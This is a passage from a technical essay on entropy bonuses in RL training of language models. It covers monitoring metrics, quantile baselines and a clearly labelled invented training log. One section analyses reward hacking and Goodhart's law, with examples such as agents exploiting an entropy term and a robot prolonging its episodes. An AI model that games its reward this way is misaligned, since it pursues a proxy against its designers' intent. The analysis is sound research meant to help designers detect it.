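SEAL is also an imperfect test of the explanation. Besides separating the attempts, it gives the model an extra training signal at every token, which might improve learning by itself. A cleaner test would reduce only the overlap between gradients and check whether entropy stays down.

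### A lasting rise under DAPO

Wu and colleagues found a different pattern in single-turn mathematics when they trained the base version of Qwen3-8B with DAPO, including its higher clipping limit. Entropy spiked between steps 10 and 80, and after step 100 it remained high and unstable while accuracy levelled off. This suggests that large rises in entropy without an entropy bonus are not limited to agents.

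The words the model was most uncertain about also changed. At step 20, they often included "wait" and "perhaps", which can introduce doubt or another approach. By step 80, "so" and "let" had become dominant, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a turn to rigid templates. The model was still highly uncertain on average, but its output no longer included much reconsideration.

High entropy may not have caused this change in vocabulary, though. Wu and colleagues also trained a model with the ordinary clipping limit. In both runs, words like "wait" became more common as accuracy improved, then the two trends separated and accuracy levelled off.

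The higher clipping limit probably contributes to the rise in entropy. Petrenko and colleagues argue that it allows larger increases in entropy than decreases, so random changes add up to a rise. But in their experiments, the same limits kept entropy stable, so the outcome must also depend on the model, the task or other settings.

Wu and colleagues lowered the limit from 28 to 20 per cent, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 39.7 to 32.3 per cent and the plateau remained. They then split the model's answers by advantage and found that most of the growth in entropy came from answers with negative advantages, so they examined how the algorithm decides which answers to penalise.

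### Changing the baseline

DAPO uses the same baseline as GRPO, the group's average reward. Quantile advantage estimation (QAE) replaces the average with a quantile of the rewards. When rewards are 0 or 1, the recommended quantile, K = 0.4, gives a baseline of 0 if at most 60 per cent of answers are correct and 1 if more are.

The table shows the resulting advantages, after division by the standard deviation, for groups of eight.

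| Correct answers | Average baseline: correct / wrong | QAE: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +2.31 / 0 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / −2.31 |

The model learns only from its successes on hard questions and only from its failures on easy ones. About 80 per cent of answers have an advantage of zero.

Wu and colleagues offer a proof that this baseline limits the rise of entropy on hard questions and its fall on easy ones, but the formula in the proof leaves out a cancellation. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change a softmax policy's average update, because the effects on the different answers cancel out. With large groups, the first update on a fresh batch therefore has almost the same average direction under either baseline. The choice of baseline can still matter in small groups, or when the algorithm reuses a batch and clips some of the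 updates, but the evidence for QAE has to come from experiments.

Those experiments suggest that the baseline affects entropy. QAE kept entropy lower and steadier in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Raising K to 0.8, which makes the algorithm penalise failures on more questions, drove entropy up and made answers longer. Lowering it to 0.2 kept entropy low, but accuracy improved little. Removing only the penalties for failures on hard questions worked almost as well as full QAE, which is the most direct evidence that those penalties were harmful.

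QAE also improved most scores. The table shows single-answer accuracy, in per cent, before and after adding QAE to four methods. GSPO is similar to GRPO but clips whole answers instead of single tokens.

| Method and model size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 8 billion | 39.7 → 48.2 | 32.7 → 34.9 | 92.1 → 93.0 |
| Clip-Cov, 8 billion | 42.4 → 46.0 | 33.0 → 37.4 | 87.4 → 90.2 |
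| KL-Cov, 8 billion | 44.9 → 44.7 | 33.3 → 33.4 | 86.0 → 88.0 |
| GSPO, 30 billion | 43.8 → 47.5 | 31.2 → 32.5 | 90.0 → 89.4 |

The largest gain is in the first row, on AIME 2024. The chance of solving one of its questions within 16 attempts rose only from 71.2 to 71.6 per cent, so QAE mostly made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve. Wu and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs, and the AIME sets are small, so the smaller gains may be noise.

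### Telling paid and unpaid rises apart

The clearest difference between entropy rising without a bonus and exploding under one is which tokens gain probability. When a bonus made entropy explode in Jiang and colleagues' model, the model spread its probability over almost the whole vocabulary and wrote gibberish. The agents without a bonus mostly produced recognisable sentences, though often repeated or false ones, and the DAPO model kept solving mathematics problems.

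But a bonus can also produce readable repetition, as it did in one of Shen's runs. A nearly uniform distribution over the vocabulary is a good reason to suspect a bonus, but repetition could come from either cause.

Whether the rise reverses is a weaker clue to its cause. Without a bonus, the task reward can bring entropy back down, as it did in most of the agents, whereas a bonus leaves no incentive for a policy that has become random to recover. However, entropy stayed high under DAPO, and the small Llama model did not regain its reward on WebShop. A rise caused by a bonus can also reverse if the algorithm lowers β in time.

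The best test of whether the bonus caused a rise in entropy is to train the same model again with β set to zero. Jiang and colleagues had such a run, and its entropy fell, so there is good reason to think the bonus caused the entropy explosion they saw. Mistral varied the dataset instead of the coefficient, so its comparison can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the data.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues include a matching run with a bonus, so the differences between entropy rises with and without a bonus come from comparing different models, tasks and measurements. It is also unclear whether the two papers describe one mechanism or two. Both groups attribute the rise to penalties for failed attempts, but neither tests whether QAE would curb the rise in the agents or whether SEAL would help with DAPO.

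The causes could also act together. The bonus pushes harder on an unlikely token as its probability grows, so interference that moves some probability to useless tokens could strengthen the effect of a small bonus. Removing either cause might then be enough to prevent the explosion. To detect this, researchers would need four versions of the same run: one with both the bonus and the penalties for failure, one with only the bonus, one with only the penalties, and one with neither.

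## Telling useful from degenerate entropy during a long run

Training the same model again with β set to zero shows whether the bonus raised entropy, but repeating a run that takes weeks is impractical for most teams. They need measurements they can use during training, and average policy entropy alone is a poor guide to a model's progress. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and compared its entropy with its test scores. The rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was +0.42 for AIME 2024 and +0.63 for a test of following instructions, but −0.89 for a programming test. These figures don't establish a cause, because entropy and scores can drift over a run for unrelated reasons.

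Higher entropy did accompany more varied responses in the same experiments, so it carries some information, but responses can vary in wording alone.

### Productive and wasted entropy

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, suggests interpreting entropy alongside the score on held-out questions. The book draws on training runs that used one or a few GPUs and distinguishes four regimes.

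| Entropy | Held-out score | Verma's name for it | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds up at the forks | Rises | Productive fork entropy | Continue |
| Falls | Rises | Productive compression | Continue until the score levels off |
| Falls | Levels off or falls | Wasted compression | Stop or reset |
| Rises everywhere | Doesn't move | Sprayed entropy | Aim entropy at the forks |

The second row includes a correction. Verma at first called the entropy drop wasted in a whole group of runs where entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08, but one of these runs was still improving on held-out questions and turned out to be the best. A rule that stops training below a minimum entropy would have ended that run.

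Sprayed entropy is the closest of the four to the degenerate kind. The evidence for the scheme is thin because it comes from one author's small-budget runs, and the evidence about forks comes only from mathematics. Verma also defines entropy as productive when it supports held-out improvement, but a rising score doesn't show that the entropy supported it. A bonus could be adding synonyms while the task reward produces all the improvement, and the run would still fall in the first row.

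### Probability outside the original nucleus

A more specific check uses a frozen copy of the model from before training. At each position, find the original model's nucleus, then add up the probability that the current policy gives to every other token:

outside share = average over positions of Σ π(a|s), summed over tokens a outside the original nucleus

With p = 0.99, the original model puts up to 1 per cent of its probability outside the top-p set. That share stays near its starting value if the policy is splitting its probability between two sensible continuations, but rises if the bonus is spreading probability over useless tokens. In a full entropy explosion, it approaches 100 per cent.

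In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a related count, the number of tokens in the current policy's own nucleus at p = 0.95, and treat a larger count as a sign of stronger exploration. But useless tokens that enter the nucleus also raise the count, so the comparison must use the original nucleus.

Computing the outside share takes one pass of the original model over text the policy has already written. The measure misses synonyms, which lie inside the nucleus, and counts a good token as a leak if the original model gave it low probability. It also misses some later leaks after a stray token, because the original model's next-token distribution becomes flatter and its nucleus widens. Computing the share on a fixed set of texts written before training began avoids this last problem.

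### Entropy by position

Averaging entropy separately for each part of an answer shows where the uncertainty is:

h(x) = average entropy of the tokens a fraction x of the way through the answer

Deng and colleagues found that entropy in ordinary GRPO training follows a U-shape, high at the beginning and end of a response. In Jiang and colleagues' model whose entropy exploded, it was high at nearly every position. A profile that flattens while average entropy stays the same is therefore a warning sign.

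To test whether a peak matters, Deng and colleagues replaced a token with its most likely alternative and let the model finish the answer several times from each version:

effect = accuracy after the original token − accuracy after the replacement

Replacing uncertain tokens early in an answer changed accuracy considerably, but replacing late ones had little effect. The effect should be close to zero for a pair of synonyms, but it would also be zero for two different methods that work equally well. The test takes a lot of compute. With 32 continuations from each version and an accuracy near 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference is 12.5 percentage points, so the test can detect only a large effect at a single position.

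The profile takes little extra compute if the training code already calculates entropy at every token. If it doesn't, a small sample of answers is enough for monitoring. The main risk is misreading a change in the mix of questions as a change in the policy. Deng and colleagues found that wrong answers have higher entropy near the end than right ones, so a harder batch can raise the end of the curve even when the policy hasn't changed. Keeping the questions fixed and plotting right and wrong answers separately helps.

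### Answers to a fixed set of questions

Neither measurement shows whether the model still finds solutions. For that, designers can sample n answers to each question in a fixed test set, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 32 answers is correct, the estimate for pass@8 is 25 per cent. Using all 32 answers gives a steadier estimate than drawing eight and checking whether one is right.

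If entropy is useful, pass@k should stay steady or rise, so high token entropy with falling pass@k suggests that the entropy is degenerate. The answer-level entropy described earlier can be computed from the same samples, but it is harder to interpret because it falls when accuracy improves and can rise when noise makes the wrong answers more varied.

It also helps to track individual questions. In their comparison of models before and after RLVR, Wu and colleagues tested two published versions of NVIDIA's ProRL model on 3,404 questions. The first version solved 36 questions that the base model had missed but failed 163 that the base model had solved. For the second version, the counts were 48 and 175. The net change is −127 in both cases, which hides the greater turnover in the second version.

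They also followed a DAPO run through 300 steps with 256 attempts per question. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained five and lost 61 by step 300. On two other problem sets, coverage rose above its starting level partway through and ended below it, so a single test at the end would not have shown the temporary gain.

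These tests need a lot of computing. OlympiadBench alone takes 172,800 answers per checkpoint at 256 attempts per problem, so a smaller test with fewer attempts has to be used between the full tests. Even repeated failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. After 256 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

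### Sampled and most likely answers

In the one-token problem worked out earlier, the optimal policy could be wrong most of the time when it sampled, although its most likely action was always right. This suggests another check:

gap = accuracy when always taking the most likely token − average accuracy of sampled answers

If the randomness consists of choices between methods that work, the gap should be small. A gap that widens while pass@k stays flat means that the model can do better than its samples show, and that the randomness is lowering reward without leading to new solutions. The check requires only one extra answer per question.

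The gap between greedy and sampled accuracy can be small even when noise has damaged the policy's preferences, because both accuracies can fall together. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, also doesn't always produce the most likely answer and can get the model caught in a loop. Verma warns that a checkpoint can look fine under greedy decoding and worse under the sampling used in a different test, so the decoding settings have to stay the same throughout.

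The probabilities of sampled answers can also help distinguish useful entropy from degenerate entropy. Jin and colleagues compared average log-probabilities for right and wrong answers. GRPO raised both and narrowed the difference between them, so the model became more confident overall, but its confidence was a weaker sign that an answer was right. An entropy bonus of 0.001 or 0.002 reduced this effect, while a negative bonus made it worse. An entropy bonus can therefore do some good even if it leads to no new solutions.

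### Episode length and executed actions

Recording episode length adds almost no overhead. The useful figures are the average number of steps, the share of episodes that hit the time limit and the task reward per step. Yu and colleagues' robot was meant to walk, and the sign of failure was that its episodes lasted until the time limit without it walking.

For language models, response length is more ambiguous. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on prolonged training of a model in the same series as ProRL, describes a sudden increase in length that came mainly from the model repeating answers and failing to stop. The team added a penalty for responses that didn't end properly. Length rose again in a later stage, but this time held-out scores improved with it.

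Where a machine or program changes the agent's actions before carrying them out, entropy should come from what it actually did:

executed entropy = −Σ q(b) ln q(b)

Here q(b) is the share of executed actions that fall into bin b. In the clipped example, widening the bell curve raised the intended entropy but lowered the executed entropy. For an agent that operates software, the equivalent of executed entropy is the variety of commands the software ran, excluding the text around them.

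The simulator's log usually contains this information already. Low executed entropy can be right for the task, such as when full force works best. An agent with high executed entropy can still explore little, like the one that steps left or right on a coin flip, so it also helps to count the places the agent reaches.

### The bonus's share of the gradient

Another measurement compares the strength of the two forces on the policy:

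share = β‖∇H‖ / (‖∇R‖ + β‖∇H‖)

R is the expected task reward, H is the policy entropy, and the double bars denote the length of a gradient. In the earlier example of a correct token with a probability of 0.99, the bonus's share of the push on that token's score was 62 per cent at β = 0.1. *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this kind of imbalance as the reason a large starting coefficient hurt learning on simulated robots.

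A low share for the bonus means that the reward is driving most of the change in the policy, and a share that keeps rising is a reason to look closer. The level itself can be misleading, because when training settles at the optimum of the combined objective, the two gradients cancel and the share is exactly 50 per cent, whether the policy is nearly always right or usually wrong. Noise also distorts the share, because a gradient from one batch is longer than the true average gradient, which usually inflates the task's part more than the bonus's. Averaging the gradients over many batches before measuring their length reduces this error.

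A full comparison needs a separate backward pass for each term. Deng and colleagues approximate the task gradient with less compute by using only the model's output layer, and the same approximation works for the bonus. Recording how many groups of answers are all right or all wrong also helps, because the reward does not counteract the bonus in those groups.

### Setting the coefficient to zero in one branch

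All of these measurements are indirect. A more direct test is to stop paying for entropy and see what remains:

1. Save a checkpoint, including the optimiser's internal state and the order of the remaining training questions.
2. Continue one branch with the bonus as before. In the other, set β to zero and switch off any controller that would raise it again.
3. After a fixed number of updates, give both branches the same test questions and compare them with the checkpoint. Repeat with several random seeds.

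Entropy will probably fall in the branch without the bonus either way, since training on reward tends to reduce it. The important comparison is what each branch can do afterwards. If the bonus was useful, the model should still solve the questions it learned to solve with the bonus after the bonus is removed, or the branch that keeps the bonus should go on to solve questions that the other doesn't. If the entropy was degenerate, it should disappear with little loss in performance, and single-answer accuracy may well rise.

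This pattern fails in two cases. A policy that already writes gibberish gets no task reward, so nothing pulls its entropy down after the bonus is removed. Degenerate behaviour can also outlast the bonus. The walking robot, for example, stayed in the splits long after its entropy reward had faded. The branches therefore have to run long enough for the policy to unlearn a habit, and entropy that persists is not necessarily useful.

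When entropy is part of the reward, the critic's value estimates also take time to adjust after it is removed. A third branch could remove entropy from the critic but keep it in the actor's loss, as SACLite does, to separate its effects on the critic and the actor.

No published run seems to do exactly this, though one could easily be in an appendix under another name. The closest is an experiment by Petrenko and colleagues, who trained models with preserved or collapsed entropy on a second task. It shows that a model's remaining entropy can matter for later learning. But it compares whole training methods, and the models that preserved entropy kept their entropy controls during the second task.

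Other researchers have lowered the coefficient gradually without keeping a second branch for comparison. Ahmed and colleagues' grid agents kept the better solution after their entropy reward had faded, as they should if the bonus was useful, but those agents learned from exact gradients. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020) reports a worse result after lowering the coefficient steadily to zero by the end of training. Its agent, which climbs a tower whose higher floors introduce new tasks, sometimes got stuck at the corner of a door, endlessly moving forward. The paper suggests that the policy had become too deterministic, and notes that an agent facing new tasks still needs to explore.

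*Yahtzee* (2026), a paper on the dice game, keeps the entropy coefficient above zero. Its baseline schedule lowers the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.02 for decisions about rolling and from 0.03 to 0.01 for decisions about scoring.

For language models, *ReToolSQL* (2026) comes closest, though it uses a different incentive. It trains a model to write database queries and penalises it for moving away from the starting model. The weight of this penalty drops from 0.005 to 0.001 at step 40 and to zero at step 80. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within about 40 steps and accuracy levelled off, whereas accuracy kept improving well past that point when the penalty was used. This is evidence that an early penalty can improve later accuracy, but no branch of the run kept the penalty after step 80, so the effect of removing it is unknown.

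### A coefficient for each stage

A coefficient that works at the start of a long run can fail later because both the data and the model change. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two runs with identical settings, including β = 0.001, but different mathematics datasets. Entropy fell steadily on one dataset and rose steadily on the other. Mistral had seen a similar reversal after adding programming problems, but both Skywork datasets covered the same subject.

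Researchers often change the training data during a long run. *Scaling Up RL* used eight training stages and added instruction-following tasks in the third. It also changed the number of answers per question and, at the end, the length limit. If the objective had included an entropy bonus, each of these changes could have required a new coefficient.

Deng and colleagues describe an early stage in which accuracy climbs quickly, followed by a plateau on which more than 99 per cent of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update. An entropy coefficient that suited the early stage may be too strong on the plateau.

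### When a controller holds entropy steady

Adaptive coefficients address this problem but remove a warning signal. If a controller holds entropy at its target, the entropy curve mainly shows that the controller works. A problem may instead show up in the coefficient, which the controller adjusts to hold that target.

Jin and colleagues set the target to the model's entropy before training, measured on 1,000 questions. Entropy dropped at first, then returned to the target and fluctuated around it, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook the run without a bonus. The result is encouraging, but the entropy curve would be just as flat if the controller were maintaining entropy through synonyms or noise.

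The coefficient then becomes the main number to monitor. If it keeps rising, the controller needs an increasingly large bonus to maintain the same entropy, which may mean that the reward is narrowing the policy or that random tokens are replacing real alternatives. If it stays at its maximum, the controller cannot strengthen the bonus any further. If it falls to its minimum while entropy stays high, something other than the bonus is keeping entropy up, as in the rises without a bonus described earlier. With a method like Skywork's, which switches the bonus off above the target, the log should record both the stored coefficient and the one actually applied.

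Some controllers have no coefficient. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Entrocraft, which steers entropy by choosing which answers to learn from. It discards answers with positive advantages when entropy is too low and those with negative advantages when entropy is too high. With Entrocraft, the quantity to watch is the share of answers discarded.

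Entrocraft also allows entropy schedules to be compared directly. A target that started high and declined slowly and linearly worked best, and training kept improving for up to four times as long before levelling off. So a slow fall in entropy can be part of a healthy run, as it is in Verma's second row.

### Keeping the reference fixed

Small changes add up over a long run, and some training methods hide them. Many runs penalise the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model:

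KL = Σ π(a|s) ln [π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, the reference π₀ is usually a frozen copy of the starting model. ProRL instead resets the reference periodically during training. *Scaling Up RL* explains that the penalty can otherwise come to dominate the loss and leave little room for improvement. The team therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy, usually when held-out scores stalled or fell, and performance began improving again.

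The recorded divergence returns to zero each time the reference model is reset. Suppose a run has eight stages, each starting with a reset, and the total probability of useless tokens grows by half in every stage, rising from 0.2 per cent to 5.1 per cent over the run. If nothing else changes, the final divergence is only 0.004 nats per token from the latest reference, but 0.12 nats from the original model, about 30 times as much.

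A run can reset the reference for training and still keep another copy for measurement. Verma recommends comparing the policy with the base model on a fixed batch of neutral text every 25 to 50 steps, and estimates the overhead of a whole set of such internal checks at about 9 per cent of training.

### A worked log

The log below is an invented example of a language model training on mathematics with an adaptive entropy bonus and a target entropy of 0.40 nats. The test set has 200 questions, with 32 sampled answers to each.

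| Measurement | Step 500 | Step 1,000 | Step 1,500 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy (nats) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Coefficient β | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 | 0.0040 |
| Bonus's share of the gradient | 12% | 17% | 34% | 58% |
| Probability outside the original nucleus | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Entropy in the first fifth of answers (nats) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
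| Entropy in the middle fifth (nats) | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Answer-level entropy (nats) | 1.20 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Answers that hit the length limit | 2% | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Accuracy, most likely tokens | 55% | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Accuracy, sampled answers | 52% | 55% | 53% | 49% |
| Questions solved at least once | 158 | 161 | 154 | 146 |
| Gained / lost since step 500 | – | 6 / 3 | 4 / 8 | 3 / 15 |

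The first row shows no sign of entropy collapse. The other rows also look fine at step 1,000. The coefficient has risen by half, but accuracy is up and the model solves more questions.

By step 1,500 the measurements have changed, but each change has a possible harmless explanation. Longer answers might reflect more careful reasoning, and the tokens outside the nucleus might be new and useful. The eight lost questions could be bad luck. If 20 questions each had a true success rate of 1 in 32, about seven would go unsolved by chance.

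The policy now gives up more task reward to earn the entropy bonus, and its uncertainty has moved from the opening of the answer to the middle. Accuracy is falling for sampled answers but is slightly higher than before under greedy decoding. These changes are harder to dismiss together than individually, and they justify the compute needed for a branch test.

Suppose the designer trains a second branch from the checkpoint at step 1,500 to step 2,000 with β at zero. Its entropy falls to 0.19 nats, its sampled accuracy rises to 60 per cent, and it solves 155 questions. The branch that kept the bonus, shown in the last column of the table, has 49 per cent accuracy and solves 146 questions. The nine-question difference needs repeating with other seeds, but in this pair the extra entropy lowered accuracy without increasing the number of questions solved. If the branch with the bonus had instead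 solved 170 questions, its lower accuracy might have been acceptable, since a later stage without the bonus could have made those new successes more reliable.

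## Goodhart's law or a badly weighted objective

Researchers who add entropy bonuses to language-model training widely report that the results depend heavily on the bonus's coefficient, β, but they disagree about what to conclude. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues) attributes the sensitivity to keeping β fixed and proposes an adaptive coefficient. *Rethinking Exploration in RLVR* (Gu, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes the same sensitivity, adds that the gains are marginal, and argues for rethinking the approach.

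Researchers disagree about what to call the failure. One view is that the agent maximised the objective it was given and did not game it, so the fault was the designer's choice of β, the weight on the entropy bonus. The other view is that the failure is an example of Goodhart's law, because entropy was a proxy for exploration and stopped tracking it once the agent was trained to increase entropy. Sensitivity to β is consistent with both views.

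### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true reward(π) > true reward(π′)

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is not hackable if the robot must clean each room completely or not at all. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

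Safe proxies like this no longer exist once policies can choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant across policies. The theorem covers rewards that assign a fixed number to each action in each state. Policy entropy isn't a reward of this kind, because an action's contribution depends on how likely the policy is to choose it.

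The definition still applies by analogy. In the earlier four-action example, changing the action probabilities from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.25 each raises entropy from 0.94 to 1.39 nats but lowers the average reward from 0.7 to 0.25.

The combined objective, reward plus β times entropy, is also hackable at every β above zero. Suppose a policy always takes the better of two actions, worth 1 and 0. If it instead takes the worse one with a tiny probability x, reward falls by x and entropy rises by about x(1 + ln(1/x)). The bonus outweighs the loss whenever x is below e^(1 − 1/β). At β = 0.01 that limit is about 10^−43, so an agent that exploited this would practically never take the worse action. Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict, arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking.

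*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting rule, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

The case at β = 0.01 now correctly counts as harmless, but whether other cases do depends on the reference. In the one-token problem with 150,000 actions and β = 0.1, the optimal policy is right 12.8 per cent of the time, which is far better than random choice but far worse than a trained model that starts at 99 per cent.

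### Four ways to lose the connection

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts failures by how the measure diverges from the goal. The examples in the last column apply its categories to entropy.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for its error | A policy with varied methods also has varied wording |
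| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | A little more entropy helps a model, but 11.9 nats per token is noise |
| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without the goal | Training evens out the choice among ten dead buttons |
| Adversarial | An agent with other goals acts on the measure | A robot prolongs its episodes |

The adversarial category may seem too strong for a robot doing the splits, but it includes a case with the same formula as an entropy reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The regulator adds a measure to the agent's existing goal:

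new goal = old goal + measure

The agent then raises the measure through a cause that the regulator had ignored. For the walking robot, that cause was episode length. The agent doesn't need to understand or intend anything to do this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and none of the entropy failures so far requires that.

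The damage can also vary with how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law appears only in a very weak form. If extreme errors are common enough, it appears in a strong form, where the highest measurements tend to go with lower values of the goal. Splitting probability evenly between synonyms resembles the weak form, since it raises the bonus without hurting task performance. An entropy explosion resembles the strong form, because more entropy then means less of what the designer wanted.

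### Proxy and target as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of how a proxy loses its connection to the true reward. It describes a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. Each policy is then a point, and together the policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this solid, and expected reward increases at a constant rate in that direction.

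The true reward and the proxy usually point in different directions. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, a policy that starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction also gains true reward. When it reaches a face, it can only move along that face, where the proxy may keep rising while the true reward falls.

A problem with three actions shows how this works. Their proxy rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0.4, which puts the two directions about 42 degrees apart. A uniform policy earns a true reward of 0.47. Optimising the proxy first removes most of the probability from the worst action, and the true reward rises to about 0.64. Further optimisation shifts probability from the second action to the third, which has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, and the true reward falls to 0.40, below that of the uniform policy.

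Karwowski and colleagues found a drop of this kind in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, which used small simulated problems and randomly generated rewards. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which needs an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true reward. The rule prevented every drop, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

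In these experiments, entropy limits how hard the policy optimises the proxy, instead of serving as the proxy itself. With a large weight β on the entropy term, the policy stays nearly uniform, and as β approaches zero it maximises the proxy. In the three-action example, β = 0.3 gives a true reward of 0.64. An entropy bonus can therefore protect the designer's real goal when the task reward is flawed, because it keeps the agent from fully optimising that reward.

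An entropy bonus pulls the policy towards uniform, where entropy is highest, so whether it helps depends on the current policy. With four actions, the bonus helps if the right action has a probability of 0.1, since a uniform policy would raise that to 0.25, but it hurts if the probability is already 0.7. Entropy can therefore be a good proxy early in training and a bad one later, which is an argument for lowering β as the policy improves.

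Karwowski and colleagues use the term "Goodharting" only when the true reward rises before it falls. Huang and colleagues' results on short Countdown answers show this pattern as β increases, rather than over training time, since small values improved accuracy and a larger one cut it sharply. The five-node chain doesn't fit this definition, because SAC with a fixed β made almost no progress at any stage.

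### Entropy as part of the goal

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, presents a framework in which entropy isn't a proxy at all. The aim is a policy that produces each possible sequence of actions with a probability proportional to exp(total reward). In a world without randomness, the policy closest to this distribution is the one that maximises

expected reward + entropy, summed over all steps

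Closeness means a small KL divergence. β is optional, since dividing every reward by β has the same effect on the policy. The entropy term follows from the stated aim, so it isn't a proxy that could diverge from some other quantity it was supposed to measure.

From this point of view, the agent that never finishes the five-node chain has found the right answer. Each extra step costs 0.05, so at β = 0.2 it multiplies the weight of any single path by exp(−0.05/0.2), or 0.78. But each step also lets the agent choose from a range of actions of width 2, so the total weight of all paths grows by a factor of 1.56 per step, ignoring the few paths that reach the end. Long, aimless episodes dominate because there are so many of them. The growth stops once β falls to 0.05/ln 2, or about 0.07, the threshold found earlier by comparing rewards.

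Levine's derivation shows why a designer might still object. When outcomes are partly random, the simplest version of the inference produces a policy that relies on good luck and takes extreme risks for a chance of a high reward. Levine calls this undesirable in many cases and changes the derivation so that it no longer treats chance as under the policy's control. The change is based on what people want from a controller, and they can judge an entropy term by the same standard.

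Levine also says that the choice of reward "often blurs the line between algorithm and objective". For Eysenbach and Levine's robot arm, varied routes were useful in themselves, because an obstacle might block one of them. Someone training a model on mathematics usually wants correct answers and adds entropy only to help find them. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether entropy is a goal or a proxy depends on why the designer included it.

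### A test in two parts

Two questions help to separate the possible diagnoses:

- Does the degenerate policy score higher on the full stated objective, including the bonus, than the behaviour the designer wanted?
- Would some coefficient above zero have given the designer what the bonus was for?

The coefficient must be above zero because β = 0 always removes the bonus's harm, along with any exploration it might have added.

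| Does the degenerate policy score higher? | Would some coefficient have worked? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The objective was badly weighted |
| Yes | No | Entropy was the wrong proxy |
| No | Yes or no | The optimiser failed |

A policy can become random because the optimiser fails, even when a less random policy would score higher on the objective. This failure is easy to overlook, and changing the weight or the proxy might hide it without explaining it.

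The score comparison doesn't require the degenerate policy to be the best one possible. Skalse and colleagues point out that not every known example of reward hacking is optimal for the proxy. They define optimisation as a search that tends towards higher proxy reward, whether or not it reaches a maximum.

### The chain and the walking robot

In the five-node chain at β = 0.2, acting randomly without finishing earns a total of nearly 9, while going straight to the end earns less than −1. The agent did optimise its objective, but finishing is the better choice when β is below about 0.07, so the entropy bonus was weighted too heavily.

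But Yu and colleagues' version with entropy only in the loss learned faster than SAC with a tuned β, so reducing the weight wasn't the best remedy. The designer also has to decide where to put the bonus, and tuning the weight can't fully make up for a bad choice.

In Zhang, Chang and Gao's two-step problem, the bad state scores higher than the good one only if β exceeds about 0.87, so the fault is again a badly weighted objective. But they also prove that traps can exist at any fixed β, so although reweighting can fix a single task, no fixed β is safe for every task.

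Early in the walking robot's training, with β at 1, the entropy reward was large enough that staying in the splits may have scored higher than trying to walk and falling over. If so, the optimiser was faithfully maximising the objective it was given. By 2 million steps the entropy reward had almost disappeared, and the optimiser was failing, because the robot was still in the splits when a policy that walked to the goal would have scored far higher on the objective.

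### The clipped action and the synonyms

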